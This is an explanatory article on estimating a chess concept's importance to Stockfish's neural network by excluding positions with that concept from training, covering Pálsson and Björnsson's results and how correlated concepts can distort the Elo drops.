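# Measuring a concept's importance by excluding it from training, and the error that correlated concepts cause

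## Concepts, chess networks and playing strength

Excluding a concept from training is a way to estimate how much it matters to a neural network. A researcher removes every training example in which the concept appears, trains a new network from scratch on the rest, and measures how much worse it performs than a network trained on all the data. In chess, the concept might be that only one side still has both its bishops, and performing worse means scoring fewer points in games. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, applied this method to Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any human player, excluding six concepts one at a time. Their work is part of interpretability research, which studies what trained networks have learned and how that shapes their output.

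Chess positions that share one concept tend to share others, so leaving them out can deprive the network of training on several concepts at once. The whole loss in strength is then attributed to a single concept, which is a known weakness of the method and a form of what statisticians call confounding.

### From position to move

A chess engine chooses its moves using a search and an evaluation. The evaluation estimates, as a single number, how good a position is for the side to move. The search explores sequences of moves, scores the positions at the end of each, and works backward from those scores, assuming each side picks its best move. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips any sequence that can no longer affect the choice.

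Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), contrasts Stockfish with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero has a large network that outputs both a score and a set of promising moves, and it evaluates about 20,000 positions per move. Stockfish has a small network that outputs only the score, and it evaluates about 20 million positions per move. Because Stockfish's network is small, Pálsson could train versions of it on a single desktop computer.

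Search also corrects some of the evaluation's mistakes. If the network overrates a position in which a knight is about to be captured, searching two moves ahead will usually fix the score. A gap in the network's knowledge therefore loses games only when search can't make up for it.

Stockfish originally evaluated positions with a formula that experts had built by hand from chess concepts such as material and king safety. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth, so that it learned to estimate the result of a search in one step. The engine gained more than 80 Elo points, on a scale explained below.

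The network's input records which pieces stand on which squares. A single linear layer turns this into several hundred numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs. A move affects only one or two pieces, so the engine can adjust the old sums instead of recomputing them, which is why the network is called "efficiently updatable".

Behind the linear layer stand eight sub-networks, of which the engine uses exactly one for any given position. It chooses by the number of pieces on the board, kings and pawns included:

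bucket = (number of pieces − 1) / 4, rounded down

The starting position has 32 pieces and goes to bucket 7, while an endgame with four pieces or fewer goes to bucket 0. The developers introduced this layout in May 2021. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606* (2021) reproduces their description, which gives the layer sizes at that time. The shared layer produced 512 numbers from each player's point of view, and each sub-network reduced these to 16, then 32, then the final score. Between layers, the network clips values that are too low or too high. Without some such non-linear step, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The shared layer also passes a value for each piece on its square straight to the output, so a plain count of material can reach the score without going through a sub-network.

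Pálsson and Björnsson worked with Stockfish 15.1, which has the same layout. During training, every position adjusts the shared layer but only one of the eight sub-networks. A position with 30 pieces and one with six adjust few of the same weights outside the shared layer, so Pálsson and Björnsson expect the sub-networks to learn many of the same concepts separately, each for its own phase of the game. The network probably stores information about queens, for example, in several places, partly in weights that it also uses for everything else.

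### Concepts, and what a probe can tell about them

The definition of a concept that researchers use here is deliberately thin. For McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a concept is any function, fixed in advance, that takes the network's input and returns a number. The concepts that matter for exclusion return only yes or no:

c(x) = 1 if position x has the property, and 0 if it does not.

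One example is "only one side has a bishop pair". According to chess books, two bishops that together cover the light and dark squares are worth more than the sum of their individual values. The function returns 1 whether White or Black has the pair, so it does not indicate which player has the advantage. Another example is "exactly five pawns stand on dark squares", which Pálsson and Björnsson made up because they expected it to be unrelated to who is winning. A short program can check either rule on millions of positions, and the result does not depend on any network.

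To find out whether a network contains information about a concept, researchers train a probe. They feed a large number of positions through the finished network, record the activations (the numbers that one of its layers produces), and train a small separate model to predict the concept from those numbers alone. In the simplest case, with z for the list of activations, the probe computes

g(z) = σ(w·z + b)

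where w is a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An output above one half counts as "yes". The researchers then measure how often the probe is right on positions that it did not train on. They usually balance the data so that half the positions have the concept. An accuracy of 50% then means that the probe found nothing, and 100% means that it could read off the concept perfectly.

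High accuracy shows that the layer *encodes* the concept, meaning that a simple model can extract it. It does not show that the network *uses* the concept, which would require the network's scores to change if the information were missing. There are several ways a network can encode a concept without using it.

Information that a probe finds in a network may have come from the input. McGrath and colleagues could predict the number of each player's pieces from the raw input and from every layer of AlphaZero, at every stage of training, including the beginning. A network with random weights can't play sensible chess, so it is very unlikely to be making good use of piece counts, yet they are easy to read from it. Careful researchers therefore also probe the input or an untrained network and compare the results with those from the trained network.

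If positions with concept A nearly always have concept B, a probe for A can reach high accuracy by detecting B instead. McGrath and colleagues concede that they cannot tell the two apart from the probe's results. Testing on new positions does not help much, because A and B are correlated there too.

Finally, later layers may ignore information that an earlier layer carries, and this case matters most for judging a concept's importance. In Stockfish, for example, Pálsson and Björnsson's probes were about equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although hiding the bishop pair weakened the engine clearly more. Low probe accuracy is no more reliable as a guide to importance. Pálsson and Björnsson had already warned in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) that a network as small as Stockfish's compresses its information so tightly that a linear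 probe can have trouble separating out a concept.

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires removing the concept and observing what changes. One option is to remove the information from the activations of a trained network. Exclusion instead removes the positions from which the network would have learned the concept from the training data.

### Playing strength as a yardstick

The result of an exclusion is a pair of engines. The regular agent trained on all the data, the restricted agent on the data without one concept, and what remains is to measure how much weaker the restricted agent plays. Chess has a standard unit for this. The Elo system gives each player a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points (d is negative for the weaker player), the player's expected score per game is

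E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Equal players expect 0.5 each. To get from a match result to a rating difference, one solves for d:

d = −400 · log₁₀(1/E − 1)

Pálsson and Björnsson's restricted agent for the concept "only one side has a queen" scored 45.51% against the regular agent. Here 1/0.4551 − 1 is 1.197, and its logarithm is 0.0782, so d is about −31.3, meaning the restricted agent is about 31 Elo points weaker. (The published figure is 31.6, with a margin of error of 3.8.) This deficit, called the Elo drop, is the measure of the concept's importance. The handicap is modest, as the restricted agent would still collect about 45 or 46 points over 100 games. Near an even score, each percentage point corresponds to about seven Elo points.

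Draws have a large effect on Elo differences. When the Stockfish developers tested their eight-part network in 2021, the new version played 10,000 fast games against the old one and won 1,559, lost 934 and drew 7,507. It scored 53.1%, an advantage of 21.7 Elo points with a margin of error of 3.4 points. When the developers allowed six times as much thinking time, almost nine in ten games were drawn and the advantage shrank to 5.9 points. An Elo difference therefore depends on the match conditions as well as the two players, so comparing Elo drops from experiments with different search depths or time limits can mislead.

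Even so, playing strength is a better measure than researchers have for most networks. They usually compare a network's outputs with the correct answers on a labelled test set. For a chess network, the labels might be scores from a much deeper search. Whoever assembles the test set decides, perhaps without noticing, how much each concept counts. If only one side has the bishop pair in just one position in a hundred, a network that misjudges bishop pairs badly will still score well. Games between two engines need no labels, and the engines' own moves produce the positions, so each concept counts according to how often it comes up in play and how much it affects results. Chess also has a large teaching literature, so a researcher can at least check whether the resulting order of importance would seem reasonable to a strong player.

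A match can show that the restricted agent is 31 points weaker, but not why. Pálsson lists as an attraction of games that they are closed systems without uncontrolled confounders. This is a fair description of the match, where both agents follow the same rules, run the same search and differ only in their networks, but it does not apply to the causes of the difference in strength. Playing more games would measure that difference more precisely without separating its causes.

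### Concepts that come together

Two yes/no concepts are correlated if the presence of one changes the probability of the other. With P(A) for the share of positions that have concept A, P(B) for the share that have B, and P(A and B) for the share that have both, the usual measure is

r = (P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)) / √( P(A)·(1 − P(A)) · P(B)·(1 − P(B)) )

The correlation r is 0 when the concepts occur independently and 1 when they always occur together. In an invented set of 1,000 positions, 100 have A, 200 have B and 60 have both. If the concepts were independent, only 20 would be expected to have both. Here r is about 0.33, which most people would call a moderate correlation. But leaving out every position with A would also remove 60 of the 200 positions with B, or 30% of the examples a network could learn B from.

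Some correlations between concepts follow from the rules of chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so "the queen can be captured" cannot change to "no" without "the king is in check" changing to "yes".

Other links between concepts come from the way that people and engines play. Strong players seldom lose a queen for nothing and play on. They give it up for roughly equal value, typically two rooks or three minor pieces (knights and bishops). By the usual rule of thumb, a queen is worth 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a knight or a bishop 3. If both sides have all their pieces and White trades the queen for Black's two rooks, only Black has a queen and only White has a pair of rooks. If White gets three minor pieces instead, Black has just one left, so only White has a bishop pair and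 only White has a knight pair. That single trade makes three concepts true at once, all of them among the six that Pálsson and Björnsson studied.

The association is far from perfect, because a pawn that reaches the last rank can become a queen without any trade, and later exchanges may restore the balance in rooks or bishops. One has to count positions to learn how strong the correlation is in a particular training set. But a rule that excludes every position with a queen on only one side will also exclude many examples of how two rooks work together, or how three minor pieces hold their own against a stronger one, and an agent trained on the remainder may well play those positions worse too. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing one concept may have made the network worse at handling others correlated with it. Their restricted agent finished 31 points behind, and it is unclear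 how much of that gap comes from the loss of the queen concept itself.

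## How six concepts were hidden from Stockfish's network

Pálsson and Björnsson trained one network on all the data and six others with a different concept excluded from each. Each of the six restricted agents then played 9,000 games against the regular agent. Most of the researchers' design choices keep the two agents in a match alike except in whether their training data contained the concept.

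### Choosing the concepts

A new measure of importance is easier to trust if it first reproduces what people already agree on. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore took concepts from chess literature, some considered essential and some not. Chess books prize the bishop pair and treat it as critical to judge when a queen is worth more than two rooks or three minor pieces. Having both knights or both rooks when the opponent doesn't is supposed to matter less. The four corresponding rules test whether only one side has a queen (or several queens), a pair of bishops, a pair of rooks, or a pair of knights.

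The fifth concept is opposite-coloured bishops, where each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. Neither bishop can attack the squares the other moves on, so an extra pawn is often not enough to win an endgame.

The last concept, a made-up rule about exactly five pawns on dark squares, is a check on the method. If removing any sizeable group of positions weakened the engine, then excluding this concept should weaken it too. The check is imperfect because the concept requires at least seven pieces (five pawns and two kings), so the sub-network for four pieces or fewer loses none of its training positions. A queen advantage, by contrast, can occur with only three pieces on the board.

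A concept also could not be too common, or excluding it would leave too little data. "Both sides have a queen" would fail because excluding it would remove nearly all openings. Excluding any one of the six chosen concepts removed less than 14% of the data. Pálsson and Björnsson also plotted how often each concept occurs in each of the eight piece-count groups, and concluded that every phase of the game was still well represented. This check matters more for Stockfish than for most networks because each sub-network learns only from positions in its own group, and a concept that is rare overall can still make up a large part of one group.

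The other condition is that a concept must be able to stop being true during a game. "White has lost the right to castle" would not qualify, because it stays true for the rest of the game and is true in almost every endgame. A network trained without those positions would have trained on almost no endgames, so we could learn little about castling from its defeats. The six chosen concepts can all end. For example, an exchange can remove one of the two bishops, a player can capture the last queen, and a pawn that moves one square forward lands on a square of the other colour.

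### Training without the concept

Pálsson and Björnsson trained the networks with the Stockfish developers' program. Its data loader reads positions from a file and assembles them into batches of 16,384, and the program adjusts the network's weights after each batch. The loader already had a function called make_skip_predicate, which determines whether to skip each position. Pálsson extended this function to detect the six concepts. The loader discards any position with the excluded concept and keeps reading until the batch is full.

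Because the loader refills the batch, both agents train on the same number of batches of the same size. Pálsson could therefore leave all the training settings unchanged, and no restricted agent plays worse merely because it had fewer weight updates. However, the restricted agent trains on less varied data. According to the training program's guide, *Basic training procedure (train.py)* (Sobczyk, 2022), the loader reads its file in a loop. If 14% of the positions are removed, the agent trains on each remaining position about 1/0.86 = 1.16 times as often.

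Stockfish's developers routinely skip some positions in training. Pálsson left two standard filters switched on. One skips positions at random, so that the network gets more diverse data in a given time. The other skips positions in which the best move is a capture, because, as Sobczyk explains, the network evaluates such positions poorly and training on them makes it worse. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-60fa44e376d9.nnue* reproduces the developers' description of a later network, for which they skipped the first 28 half-moves of every game, or 14 moves by each player. The new network scored slightly better than its predecessor in two tests of about 36,500 games each. This shows that an engine doesn't necessarily get weaker when a whole class of positions is left out of its training. The gain doesn't measure what the early positions were worth, though, because the developers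 also changed other parts of the data and started from a network that was already trained.

The exclusion also leaves some information about the concept in the training data. Each training position comes with a score that reflects what is likely to happen next. If White is going to trade its queen for two rooks in two moves, the position doesn't have the concept yet, so it stays in the data with a score that reflects the coming trade. The capture filter doesn't remove it, because that filter catches only positions where the best move right now is a capture. The restricted agent probably learns something about how lone queens fare this way, which would make its Elo drop smaller than if it had learned nothing about them. It also still learns about queens in general from positions where both sides have one.

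Each network started from random weights, since a finished Stockfish network would have been quicker to train further but would already have learned the concept. As a result, the regular agent was probably weaker than the official Stockfish 15.1. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-0dd1cebea573.nnue* lists five consecutive training stages for one later official network, and only the first started from scratch. Sobczyk reports that high-quality data such as Leela's work better for improving an existing network than for training a new one. The Elo drops therefore apply to a simpler network than the official one, and excluding the same concepts from all five stages might give different numbers.

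The training data came from Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announces that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on the project's data, which anyone may use under an open licence. JWmer (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724*, says the data for that kind of network came from Leela playing against itself, and the file that Pálsson and Björnsson took from the developers' list of recommended datasets is probably similar. They took the positions for their probes from human games on the website Lichess. Engines and people don't make the same trades equally often, so concepts may be correlated differently in the two sets.

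Training ran for 500 epochs. An epoch in this program is a fixed amount of training, after which the program multiplies the learning rate by 0.992. The learning rate controls how far each batch can move the weights. It started at 0.000875 and ended below 2% of that. Sobczyk writes that networks usually need about 400 epochs to mature and improve little afterwards, so 500 should have been enough. One network took about 12 hours on a GeForce RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card, so all seven would have taken about three and a half days.

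### The matches

Each restricted agent played 9,000 games against the regular agent, 3,000 at each of the search depths 14, 15 and 16. The depth is roughly the number of half-moves that the engine looks ahead. Limiting depth instead of time keeps the computer's speed and other workload from affecting the results. Pálsson and Björnsson give only the pooled result for the three depths, so we can't check whether the Elo drops shrink with deeper search, as one would expect.

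The restricted agents never played each other. This format, which chess programmers call a gauntlet, measures every Elo drop against the same opponent. The results were as follows:

| Concept excluded | Score against the regular agent | Elo drop |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.51% (±0.54) | 31.6 (±3.8) |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 46.91% (±0.51) | 21.7 (±3.6) |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 48.33% (±0.49) | 11.7 (±3.4) |
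| Only one side has a knight pair | 48.57% (±0.49) | 10.0 (±3.8) |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | 49.04% (±0.48) | 6.7 (±3.3) |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.74% (±0.48) | 1.8 (±3.3) |

The two concepts that Pálsson and Björnsson had called critical came first, and the made-up concept came last, with a drop too small to distinguish from zero. If we leave aside opposite-coloured bishops, for which they stated no clear expectation, a random ordering of the other five concepts would put the two critical ones first and the made-up one last only one time in 30. So the measure probably picks up something that chess players would recognise as importance. However, this tests only the order of the concepts. We can't check the sizes of the drops against chess books, because the books give no Elo figures.

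Pálsson and Björnsson were slightly surprised that the rook pair did not appear to matter more than the knight pair, since two rooks support each other well on open files and in endgames. However, the two drops differ by only 1.7 points, which is well within the margin of error.

### What the margins of error cover

Pálsson and Björnsson don't define the ± in their results. They say the error bars in their graphs show one standard deviation across five splits of the data, but that applies to the probes and can't apply to a match. The meaning of the ± can be worked out from the number of games.

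If E is the average score per game and D the share of games drawn, the score of a single game has the standard deviation

s = √( E·(1 − E) − D/4 )

The standard error of the average over n games is s/√n. It indicates how far the result of a match typically strays from the result of an endless one. For the queen match, E is 0.4551 and n is 9,000. Even with no draws at all, which gives the largest possible s, the standard error would be 0.525 percentage points. The published figure is 0.54, so it can't be a single standard error. It is more likely a 95% interval, meaning 1.96 standard errors on either side. That would require about 72% of the games to be draws, which is believable, since three quarters of the games were drawn when the Stockfish developers tested their eight-part network in 2021. (The knight pair's ±3.8 looks like a slip. Its score has the same error as the rook pair's, and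 ±0.49 percentage points correspond to about 3.4 Elo points.)

On this reading, the ± measures luck in the games. The error on the difference between two Elo drops is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. The queen's drop exceeds the bishop pair's by 9.9 ± 5.2 points, and the bishop pair's exceeds the rook pair's by 10.0 ± 5.0. Luck is unlikely to explain either gap.

The ± does not include variation caused by chance in training. The network's weights start from random values, and chance also affects which positions the loader skips, so two networks trained with the same settings on the same file will differ. Sobczyk warns that such networks usually vary measurably in strength, and that testing a change meaningfully takes more than one run with the same settings. He writes that there is a good chance that at least one of four runs turns out relatively well. Occasionally a network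 comes out corrupted and plays much worse, with no other sign that anything went wrong.

A network's strength also varies within a single training run. Stockfish's documentation for the training program describes a script that finds the best network by playing matches between those saved during the run. In *Dev Builds » 20230929-2030*, Xu (2023) replaced Stockfish's default network with one from a later epoch of the same experiment. Pálsson and Björnsson don't describe any such selection, so they presumably used the network from the end of epoch 500 in their matches.

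They report no repeated training runs either. They apparently trained one regular agent and one restricted agent per concept. How much this matters depends on how much identically trained networks usually differ in Elo. There appears to be no published figure for that, and Sobczyk doesn't give one.

Suppose the strength of identically trained networks varied with a standard deviation of 5 Elo points. The difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 7, and about one in six pairs of networks would differ by 10 or more points even with the same training data. A drop of 31.6 points would still be far too large to attribute to chance, and a drop of 21.7 would very probably be too large as well. The drops for the rook pair and the knight pair would no longer be convincing, and neither would the claim that the bishop pair matters more than the rook pair.

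The result for the five pawns is weak evidence about the real figure. If that concept is indeed irrelevant, its restricted agent is effectively a second regular agent, trained on slightly different data, and the two differed by only 1.8 points. This suggests that the regular agent didn't do unusually well by chance, which would have inflated all six drops. But this is only one pair of networks, and even under the assumption of 5 points, a difference that small would occur about one time in five.

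More training runs would settle the question, and this is probably the easiest gap in the 2024 study to fill. Training four networks for each concept, plus four regular ones, would take two weeks on the same graphics card. The developers' software already supports several runs per experiment, and the guide *Basic training procedure (easy train.py)* describes a separate folder for each.

### The same kind of test in engine development

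Stockfish's developers measure the value of a search technique in much the same way, by switching it off and seeing how much Elo the engine loses. VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, did this for one technique after another, with 60,000 games each and a statistical error of about 1.8 Elo points. Razoring, which cuts short the search of positions that look hopeless, was worth about 2 points. Singular extensions, which make the engine look further ahead when one move seems much better than all the others, were worth about 60. He added the estimates to Stockfish's code as a guide to which parts might be worth working on, and advised readers to look at the broad trends and not the details.

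These tests avoid two of the problems with excluding a concept. A programmer can disable a search technique without changing any other code. No training is needed, so luck in training doesn't affect the results. Excluding a concept from training changes the whole network, including weights that have nothing to do with the concept.

Even so, the effect of switching off a piece of code depends on the rest of the program. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, repeated the measurements with 20,000 games per technique and an error of 3 points. The measured value of futility pruning, which abandons a position once its score is too extreme to affect the choice of move, had risen from about 30 points to about 50. Its code was identical apart from the thresholds, and VandeVondele attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search. He also found that the value of futility pruning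 depended a good deal on how much time the engine had, while the value of singular extensions hardly did.

The queen's 31.6 points apply to one small network, trained on Leela's data and playing at depths 14 to 16. A larger network or a longer search could well change the figure, and perhaps the concepts' ranking too.

### What else may have gone missing

Because concepts can be correlated, Pálsson and Björnsson call their measure useful but "not necessarily the entire truth". They considered this problem when choosing the six concepts, and they compared the piece values of the regular and restricted agents to look for unexpected damage. They still recommend a more thorough investigation.

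The precautions give only limited protection against this problem. Excluding a concept removes at most 14% of the data, but it can remove a far larger share of the examples of another concept. Suppose one position in 50 has a rook-pair advantage, and half of those also have a queen on only one side. Excluding the queen concept would then remove half of the examples from which the network could learn about rook pairs, although the removed examples make up just 1% of the data. The check on game phases doesn't help here, because it measures how many positions remain in each phase, not which other concepts they contain.

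One would need a count of how often each pair of concepts occurs together in the training file, which Pálsson and Björnsson don't report. A program could produce it by applying the six rules to each of the Leela positions, without any new networks or games. Pálsson has published the code for his experiments.

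## Why the loss can be credited to the wrong concept

The filter that Pálsson and Björnsson added to the training program removes whole positions, including everything else the network could have learned from them. A position where only one side has a queen may also have an exposed king, so the network loses an example of that concept too.

The restricted agent's input still records which pieces stand on which squares, so its network can detect that only one side has a queen. But the network never trained on what such a position is worth, so when one comes up in a match, it computes a score from weights shaped by other positions. Excluding these positions also removes what the network would have learned from them about other concepts.

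### The parts of an Elo drop

For an excluded concept A, one can write the Elo drop as a sum:

drop(A) = own effect + damage to overlapping concepts + loss of data + shift in game phases − substitution

The own effect is the Elo drop that losing A would cause if the network's training on all other concepts were unchanged. This is what people mean when they read an Elo drop as the importance of A. The other four terms are side effects of how the experiment removes A. Luck in training also adds random error, which averages out over repeated training runs, but averaging leaves the other terms unchanged.

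The damage to another concept B depends mainly on the overlap, the share of positions with B that also have A and so vanish when A is excluded:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(B)

The overlap is asymmetric, unlike the correlation r. If B is rare and usually occurs with A, excluding A removes most examples of B, while excluding B removes few examples of A. The overlap can also be zero. "Only one side has a bishop pair" and "opposite-coloured bishops" never hold in the same position, because the second requires each side to have exactly one bishop. Excluding the bishop pair therefore removes no examples of opposite-coloured bishops, and the network trains on those examples slightly more often because the loader refills its batches.

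Leaving out equally many positions of any kind would also weaken the agent, because it would have less training data. This effect is probably small here, since the agent trained without the five-pawn concept was only 1.8 points weaker than the regular one.

The shift in game phases also comes from the refilling. If p is the share of all positions that have A, and p_k the share within phase k, then the amount of training on phase k changes by the factor

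(1 − p_k) / (1 − p)

Say a concept occurs in 14% of all positions, but in 25% of those in one phase and 5% of those in another. Excluding the concept gives the first phase 0.75/0.86 = 0.87 times as much training as before, and the second 0.95/0.86 = 1.10 times as much. Some of Stockfish's eight sub-networks therefore get less training than in the regular agent, and others get more. This term can be negative, making the restricted agent stronger.

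Substitution means that the network makes up for the excluded concept with what it learned from related positions. It has a minus sign because the network then hasn't fully lost the concept. For example, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a simple weighted sum of piece counts to each agent's scores to see how the agents valued the pieces. The agent that had never trained on a position with a queen on only one side valued a queen about half a pawn lower than the others did. That is a small loss compared with the queen's usual value of nine pawns, so the agent had apparently learned most of that value from other positions.

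A match gives only the sum of five unknown terms, so different breakdowns can produce the same result. To take three invented examples, the queen's 31.6 points could be entirely own effect, 15 points of own effect plus 20 of damage to other concepts less 3.4 for substitution, or 45 points of own effect less 13.4 for substitution. The published figure is about twice the own effect in the second example and well below it in the third, so we don't even know whether it is too high or too low.

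The same difficulty arises in research on causal structure. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) deals with experiments in which it is uncertain which variables were changed. Such experiments may be useless for establishing what causes what, although experiments with known targets help. When concept A is excluded from training, the targets are only partly known, because a program can count how many examples of another concept B are removed with A only if someone has expressed B as a rule.

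### An invented example

In this invented example, a training set has 1,000,000 positions, of which 100,000 have concept A, 120,000 have concept B, and 80,000 have both. The correlation between A and B is about 0.7 by the formula given earlier. A's own effect is 10 Elo points and B's is 18. The example assumes that loss of data, the shift in phases and substitution are all zero, and that the damage to a concept is proportional to the share of its examples that the network loses.

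| Excluded | Positions removed | Examples of A lost | Examples of B lost | Elo drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 100% | 67% | 10 + 12 = 22 |
| B | 120,000 | 80% | 100% | 8 + 18 = 26 |
| Both | 140,000 | 100% | 100% | 10 + 18 = 28 |

Excluding A removes 80,000 of the 120,000 positions with B, or two thirds of them. The drop is therefore A's own 10 points plus two thirds of B's 18, which makes 22. A researcher who ran only this experiment would report an importance of 22 points for A, although 12 of those points are due to B. Excluding B removes 80% of the examples of A, so the drop is 18 + 8 = 26 points. The two drops add up to 48 points, but excluding both concepts causes a drop of only 28, so the separate experiments count 20 points twice.

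In this case the ranking is still correct, but the gap between the concepts has shrunk from 8 points to 4. With 9,000 games per match, a gap of 4 points would be within the margin of error. The ranking can also reverse. Suppose B occurred in only 85,000 positions, and the same 80,000 of them also had A. The loss from excluding A would then be 10 + 18 × 80/85 = 26.9 points, while the loss from excluding B would still be 26. A, the less important concept, would rank higher because excluding it also removes almost every example of B.

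A concept with no importance can also get a high importance score. If A's own effect were zero, excluding it would still cause a 12-point drop, slightly more than Pálsson and Björnsson measured for the rook pair.

Something like this may have happened with the knight pair. One of the most common exchanges in chess is a bishop for a knight. If White gives up a bishop for one of Black's knights while all the other minor pieces are on the board, only Black has a bishop pair and only White has a knight pair, so a single exchange makes both concepts true. If the bishop pair's own effect were 20 points, and half the positions with a bishop pair on only one side also had a knight pair on only one side, the damage to the bishop-pair concept would account for all 10.0 points of the knight pair's drop. Some evidence counts against such an extreme reading. In Pálsson and Björnsson's comparison of piece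 values, the agent trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, and they mention no such fault in the agent trained without the knight pair. But they don't report the overlap between the two concepts, which could well be large.

The same arithmetic gives a rough limit for the queen. The drops for the bishop, rook and knight pairs add up to 43.4 points. If these drops were entirely own effects, and one in five positions with each of these concepts also had a queen on only one side, damage to the three pairs would explain 8.7 of the queen's 31.6 points. Explaining all 31.6 points would take an overlap of 73%, which seems too high because exchanging a bishop for a knight leaves both queens on the board. On these assumptions, the queen does matter in its own right, though perhaps by much less than 31.6 points.

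### How many examples a network needs

These calculations make the simplifying but probably wrong assumption that removing two thirds of the examples of B removes two thirds of the benefit of training on B. A network usually learns more from the first thousand examples of a concept than from the hundredth thousand, so the remaining 40,000 examples of B may be nearly as useful as the original 120,000.

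Suppose that a network trained on n examples of a concept learns the share n/(n + 10,000) of it. It learns half of the concept after 10,000 examples, 80% after 40,000 and 92% after 120,000. Excluding A then removes only 13% of B's value, or 2.4 points, so A's drop is 12.4 points instead of 22. By the same calculation, B's drop is 20.7 points instead of 26. Both drops are now within three points of the concepts' own effects. If the network needed far more examples to learn a concept, the errors would be large again. In all these cases, A's drop lies between 10 points, if B is unaffected, and 28, if B is lost completely.

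Pálsson and Björnsson didn't measure such a learning curve, but they did probe each restricted agent for the concept it had never trained on. For the queen and the bishop pair, the probes were notably less accurate than in the regular agent, while for the less important concepts they were about as accurate. If removing every example of a concept barely changes the probe's accuracy, removing only some of them is unlikely to do proportional harm to how the network encodes the concept.

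Excluding a concept from training may still harm how the network uses it. Probes could still detect the rook pair and the knight pair, yet the agents trained without these concepts were 10 to 12 points weaker. A probe can recognise a knight pair from piece positions that have passed through a network's first layers, even if the network's estimate of the pair's value is wrong. The probing result therefore makes the assumption of proportional harm to playing strength somewhat less plausible, but doesn't refute it.

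All 40,000 remaining examples of B also lack A. If games resemble the training data, two thirds of the positions with B that the restricted agent meets will have A as well, and it has never trained on that combination. This matters only if A changes what B is worth, but in that case even a million examples of B without A might not be enough. For example, a player with two rooks against a queen has to guard against checks and double attacks that a player with two rooks against two rooks doesn't, so what the agent learns from rooks against rooks will probably carry over only in part.

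### Deleting a variable and deleting examples

Statisticians also measure importance by leaving something out and retraining, but they usually leave out a variable and keep all the examples. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei and colleagues (2018) called their version leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO (a covariate is an input variable). They fit a model that predicts an outcome from all the variables, fit it again without one of them, and measure how much the error on new data increases. In one of their tests, only 5 of 500 variables affected the outcome. An automatic procedure selected 17 variables, including those 5. LOCO gave clearly positive values for the 5 and values around zero for the other 12. However, all 500 variables were independent of each other.

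Correlation changes the picture, as a case with two variables shows. Let the outcome be

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

where X₁ and X₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The noise is independent of both. A model with both variables predicts X₁ + X₂, and only the noise remains as error. A model without X₁ has to estimate it from X₂. The best estimate is ρX₂, so the new model predicts (1 + ρ)X₂. Its additional error is X₁ − ρX₂, which has the variance

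1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

This is the loss in explained variance from dropping X₁. It is 1 without correlation and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9, although Y depends on X₁ equally in both cases. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, derive this result in a more general form and call the effect correlation bias. They add that the bias may be acceptable in some applications. The value 0.19 is correct if we want to know how much we would lose by no longer collecting X₁.

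The value is low because retraining raises the weight of X₂ from 1 to 1.9, which makes up for most of X₁'s contribution to the prediction. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) contrasts LOCO with a method that shuffles a variable's values without retraining the model. In our case, shuffling X₁ would add an error of variance 2 whatever the correlation, because the weight of X₂ would stay at 1.

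Exclusion retrains the network, as LOCO does, but the two methods can err in opposite directions. LOCO's values are biased low because deleting a variable leaves out what it shares with the others. At a correlation of 0.9, X₁ and X₂ together explain a variance of 3.8, but removing either one alone lowers the explained variance by only 0.19. These losses total 0.38, so the remaining 3.42 is credited to neither variable. Exclusion deletes examples instead, and can count twice what the concepts share. In the invented chess example, excluding each concept separately caused drops that added up to 48 points, while excluding both together caused a drop of 28.

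*iLOCO* (2025) uses the shortfall for variables. Its measure adds the losses from removing each of two variables separately, then subtracts the loss from removing both. A strongly negative result, such as −3.42 here, points to two variables that matter but can stand in for each other. A positive result points to an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on the other. The results can't be interpreted this way when concepts are excluded from training. The invented chess example gives 22 + 26 − 28 = +20, although its concepts only overlap and don't interact.

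*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, for the best possible models, a variable has a nonzero LOCO value only if it carries information about the outcome that the other variables together don't. An irrelevant variable therefore gets zero, however strongly it correlates with relevant ones. But excluding an irrelevant concept from training can still cause a loss, as the 12 points above show.

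A model trained without X₁ still sees every example, and the outcomes still reflect X₁'s effect, so the model can learn to use X₂ instead. A chess network trained without the positions that have A, by contrast, keeps all its inputs but gets no feedback on those positions. Nothing in its training corrects a bad score for them, and it first has to evaluate one during search. Other concepts in the discarded positions lose feedback in the same way.

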